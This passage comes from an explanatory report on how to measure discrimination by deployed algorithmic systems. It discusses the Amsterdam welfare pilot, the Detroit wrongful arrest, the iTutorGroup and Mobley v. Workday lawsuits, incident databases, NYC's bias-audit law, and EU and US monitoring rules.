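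*Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post, reports that in tests the model at first unfairly singled out migrants and men. The city corrected this, partly by giving some past cases more weight in training, but in a pilot on live applications the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by three news organisations confirms that the pilot was biased against women and that the city scrapped the system. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported the investigation for MIT Technology Review in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. It used versions of the model and data on real applicants that the city had disclosed.

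A correction fitted to past applicants can fail on new ones if the two populations differ, or if the gap it corrected was partly due to chance. The pilot revealed a problem that the earlier tests had missed, before the city extended the system to everyone. But a gap in the pilot alone does not show how the system affected disparity. The city would also need to know how often its staff wrongly investigated women and men when they chose applications themselves. MIT Technology Review reported that the pilot also found the system ineffective, which gave the city another reason to stop.

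### Whether the human baseline is too low a standard

Comparing software with biased people may seem to excuse the software too easily. A vendor could justify selling a discriminatory product on the grounds that its customers used to discriminate more. If members of group B face a 25% chance of refusal and members of group A face 15%, a member of group B has a fair complaint regardless of how officials made decisions last year.

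Rejecting the system also harms people. Officials working alone refuse 350 of every 1,000 people in group B, and the system reduces this to 250. If the office rejects the system because it is unequal, 100 more of every 1,000 people in group B will be refused. Nobody will blame that decision for the extra refusals, because they look like the office's normal practice. Some US states have held off using algorithms in child protection because they fear bias. If the Colorado estimate applied there, waiting would lead to about 34 additional injury admissions per 1,000 reported children.

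The people whom software would assist or replace are often biased. Field experiments have found discrimination by human employers, and *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* reports that Black defendants are 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to be assigned money bail. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports an estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

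The reply is strong when the only options are the system and the old way of working, but an office usually has others, such as training its officials, giving them more time or changing the rules. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that some of the benefit in Colorado came from drawing attention to a family's history, regardless of the score. If a written reminder worked as well, the county would not need a model. A fairer comparison would include the best affordable alternative without AI, ideally as another group in the trial.

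A smaller gap can also hide new victims. If a system stops wrongly investigating 100 migrants but starts wrongly investigating 60 women, total harm falls, but those women are worse off than they would have been without it. People may also object to a machine for reasons other than accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which benefit recipients distrusted AI in welfare decisions, and offering a right to appeal barely changed their minds. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted it.

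Comparing a system with current human decisions is therefore the right way to decide whether to switch to it now, provided the alternatives include better human decisions, but the comparison doesn't show that the remaining inequality is acceptable. An office could reasonably adopt the system in the example because it reduces the gap to 10 points, while requiring the supplier to find out why the gap remains and setting a date to reconsider the decision.

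### Limits on experimenting with people's lives

Randomly assigning people to have a consequential decision made with or without the system is hard to defend if the office already has good reason to think one method is better. It is easier to defend when experts disagree about which is better, or when the office can't introduce the system everywhere at once and would have to choose who goes first anyway. Someone independent should be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly being harmed.

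The law also rules out some comparisons. In Colorado, social workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child's score is 1, so Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone. Like Ben-Michael and colleagues, they had to calculate what would have happened if an algorithm had decided, which gave only a range of possible results. Showing officials the score in randomly chosen cases is less drastic, because a person still decides every case.

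Getting consent can also be difficult. A job applicant can agree to an AI interview, but families in Colorado often never learn that anyone reported them, so researchers could not ask for their permission without revealing the report. Such trials depend on ethics committees and public agencies to protect people who do not know they are taking part.

An office can test a tool at lower risk by running it in the background, where it scores real cases but no official sees the scores. This shows how often the tool and the officials disagree, and about whom, but not how officials would respond to the tool's advice. In Kentucky, the racial gap widened mainly because judges responded differently to the same recommendations.

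## Lawsuits, incident reports and legally required audits

Unlike most trials and decision records, lawsuits do not depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the system. Someone who thinks they missed out on a job because of software can sue the employer or the vendor, and a court can order the defendant to hand over evidence. Some laws also require employers to test their hiring tools and publish the results, even if no one has complained.

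### What a single case can prove

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry picture from the shop's camera with his old driving licence photograph. The police then showed his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 to settle his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition result alone.

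The settlement ended the case without a trial, but nobody disputes that the police arrested an innocent man. A case like this proves that a harm can happen, and often shows how. The police jailed Williams after relying on both the wrong match and a supposed witness who had not seen the theft.

Lawsuits can also expose a rule that a company would not have disclosed. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, after an applicant submitted two applications that were identical except for the birth date, a matched-pair test with a single pair. Only the application with the more recent birth date got an interview. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023, so these remain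 allegations. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which sorts legal cases by how much evidence the claimants could get, classifies this as a case with full access to evidence. Uber and Lyft drivers who challenged their removal from the apps had no access, and their cases failed because of arbitration.

A case cannot provide a rate of harm, which is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed. The Detroit lawsuit documents one wrongful arrest but not how many searches were run. Williams's arrest is compatible with a rate of one wrongful arrest in every 100 searches, which would be alarming, or one in 100,000, which would be much less so. The count of people harmed is also incomplete, because some never learn that software was involved. Williams found out because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong, but a rejected job applicant seldom hears anything of the kind.

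### How an incident database counts

Incident databases collect many such cases, but their totals are not a reliable measure of harm because one case can have several entries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from press reports. It has at least three entries for a single lawsuit against Workday, a company that makes recruitment software: *Workday Faces Lawsuits Over AI-Powered Discriminatory Hiring Practices* (2025), *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination* (2025) and *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026).

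An AI system wrote the summaries, which do not clearly separate allegations from facts. The explanation for the first entry states as fact that Workday's tools "have caused harm by systematically rejecting applicants", although the underlying article reported what the plaintiffs alleged. According to the third entry, a judge "largely upheld claims" that the system broke the law, but the judge had decided only that the claims could go ahead. Because all three entries concern the same unproven allegation, a tally that treated each entry as a harm would count it three times.

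The number of entries depends on much more than the number of harms:

entries = harms × share that someone notices × share of those that the press reports × entries per reported case

Suppose AI systems wrongly reject 10,000 people in one year. One in 100 notices, the press reports a tenth of those cases, and each reported case gets one entry in an incident database, for a total of 10. The next year the systems wrongly reject only 5,000 people, and one in 100 still notices, but journalists have become more interested and report three tenths of those cases, and each gets two entries. The database gains 30 entries, three times as many as the year before, even though half as many people were wrongly rejected.

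The same formula distorts comparisons between kinds of harm. A wrongful arrest has a good chance of reaching a newspaper because it is dramatic and has an identifiable victim, while a slightly lower score for thousands of older applicants has almost no chance. Such a database is still useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

### Mobley v. Workday: the allegations

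In a closely watched case about AI in hiring, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases.

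Workday denies this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer asked for, that they are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability, and that its customers keep full control of hiring.

Mobley's 100 rejections are hard to interpret without a comparison. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had had that average chance each time, independently, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would have been about 1 in 2,700. If he was applying for competitive jobs with a 1% chance each, the probability would have been 37%. With so many applicants, some will have very long runs of rejections even if the software is fair,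 and those people are the most likely to sue.

### What the court has decided

The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed and what evidence each side can get.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claims of disparate impact may proceed, but claims of intentional discrimination may not |
| 16 May 2025 | Mobley may notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who can then join the age claim |
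| 6 March 2026 | Federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to sue over disparate impact |
| 29 May 2026 | Workday need not hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data |
| 22 June 2026 | Claims under California law and one disability claim may proceed |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal against the March ruling before the case ends |

None of these rulings found that Workday's tools discriminate. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge considers whether the claim would be valid if everything in the complaint were true. Bussing, an employment lawyer, summed up the March ruling as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The 2025 decision applied a similarly lenient standard. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025),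 the decision only meant that other applicants would receive notice of the lawsuit, and Workday could later ask the court to break up the group.

The rulings nevertheless show that a software vendor can face discrimination claims over its customers' hiring. Workday does not employ the people its customers hire, and it argued that it only supplied software. The court held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate part of their hiring to Workday's tools, which recommend some candidates and reject others. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Rita Lin went further in June 2026, holding that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring, regardless of its customers' liability.

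Judge Lin also allowed a claim that the tools screened out a woman because of signs of illness, such as medical leave. The woman is a cancer survivor and has asthma, HR Dive reports. The judge struck out a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that treated Workday as an employer. She did so because the plaintiffs had added both without permission, and she did not rule on the evidence for either.

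### What disclosure could yield

To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show that older applicants did significantly worse, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the gap. Disclosure could in principle provide the evidence for all three. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". With the labels, the applicants' ages and the employers' decisions, an expert could calculate how often older and younger applicants got a "strong" and how much the label affected their chances. Employers can switch the feature on or off, so the expert could also compare how the age gap changed after employers switched it on with how it changed at employers that never did.

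The plaintiffs are far from having such data. The court ordered Workday to name the customers that used its AI features, according to People Matters, a first step towards counting the people exposed. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because the company had no legal right to demand them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead.

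The same ruling kept Workday's own bias tests secret. The court treated them as confidential legal advice because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was to advise the company, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. A public fact sheet mentioning that Workday tests for bias did not change this. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a firm that defends employers, recommend that companies run their bias testing under the direction of lawyers. If companies follow that advice, outsiders may have the most difficulty getting the best evidence about a tool.

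Workday had to produce reports on its own workforce because it uses the same tools to hire. The reports may show what it knew about disparities, but a count of employees by race and sex cannot show how many older applicants a tool marked down.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but this number measures neither harm nor exposure. It is also far smaller than the number of applications that employers rejected through Workday's system in the relevant period, which was roughly 1.1 billion by Workday's account, as reported by Labor and Employment Law Insights. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for a wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, that the data disclosed so far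 do not include age, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

If the data really lack ages, the plaintiffs have a serious problem. An expert might estimate ages from graduation dates, with the same kinds of error as inferring race from surnames. Another of Workday's arguments is much weaker. The company points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit, so the plaintiffs' accounts would consist mostly of rejections at both kinds of employer even if the features had halved older applicants' chances.

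The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. What it learns will also depend on the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge criticised them in January 2026 over evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel".

### What New York City requires employers to publish

A legally required audit must be done whether or not anyone sues. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

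For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants.

The summary must include these figures, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and the source of the data. It need not cover age or disability, so an audit of Workday's tools under this law could leave out the gap that the 15,000 allege. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although doing so might lead to a lawsuit.

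Using the median can hide a larger gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 55 from A and 45 from B score above the median. The ratio of these rates is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, and the published audit would include only this ratio. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 are from A and 5 from B, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

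*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules do not specify how the auditor should get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor combine data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues object that this can hide gaps in individual jobs.

### Why good published ratios do not show that hiring is fair

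In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters see the scores but make their own decisions can decide that it doesn't need to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the result, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the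 law.

This discretion may also explain why the published ratios look so good. An employer that gets a bad result can drop the tool, or change how recruiters use it and conclude that the law no longer applies. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 find a ratio of at least 0.8 while 40 find a lower one. If 18 of the 60 publish their audits but only one of the 40 does, 18 of the 19 published audits (95%) will show a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 60% of all the audits. Nobody knows how many unfavourable audits New York employers have left unpublished, so the published ratios cannot be used to estimate results for all employers.

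Even a complete set of honest audits would cover only the tools, not the adverts, interviews and recruiters' choices that also affect who gets hired.

Enforcement has done little to fill the gaps. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city also had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a summary from the comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections in these cases because applicants don't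 know there is a tool to complain about.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires continuing checks after a system goes into use. It classes most AI tools for recruitment as high-risk, along with tools for judging creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Providers must collect and analyse data on how these high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months and tell the provider about risks. Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities.

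Once these duties apply, they should make it easier to measure the effects of AI systems in use. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give, but the amending regulation that widened the exception for sensitive data also moved the deadline for these systems to 2 December 2027.

The duties also provide limited evidence about discrimination. The Act does not require providers to calculate selection rates by group, and companies report to regulators instead of publishing their monitoring data. Incident reporting works best for failures that someone can recognise in a single case. A hiring tool that recommends 50% of men and 40% of women may never produce a rejection that looks like an incident. To find the gap, someone has to calculate the rates from the tool's logs, which requires knowing each applicant's gender.

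### US federal and state rules

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI, and in 2026 it rescinded its guidelines on selection procedures, following an opinion from the Justice Department.

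In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), several agencies promised to apply existing law to automated systems, but the statement did not require anyone to collect data. It was still on the department's website in September 2026. This is weak evidence of current policy, because the statement refers readers to EEOC guidance that no longer exists and its warnings about discriminatory outcomes conflict with the 2025 order.

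The changes make it harder to measure the effects of deployed systems. A federal agency can investigate an employer and demand its records without first persuading a court to let a lawsuit proceed, but agencies that no longer pursue disparate impact have less reason to do so. Private claims remain possible because the statutes have not changed. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, expected more private lawsuits and state claims to replace federal cases. But private plaintiffs can wait a long time for data, as the Workday case shows, and in some places even their right to sue is uncertain. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held, as Workday argued, that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims.

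Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This is one of the more useful state rules for evaluators because it preserves the records needed to compare groups, even if nobody asks for them until much later. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify workers and applicants when they use it. Notice helps people find out that a tool assessed them, but the law does not require audits or published figures.

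Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law affects who is liable and gives employers a motive to check their tools, but it does not itself produce data. New York City has passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could provide evidence missing from the bias audits, which do not look beyond the tool's output. But unless it also covers rejected applicants, it will miss the people Local Law 144 was mainly meant to protect.
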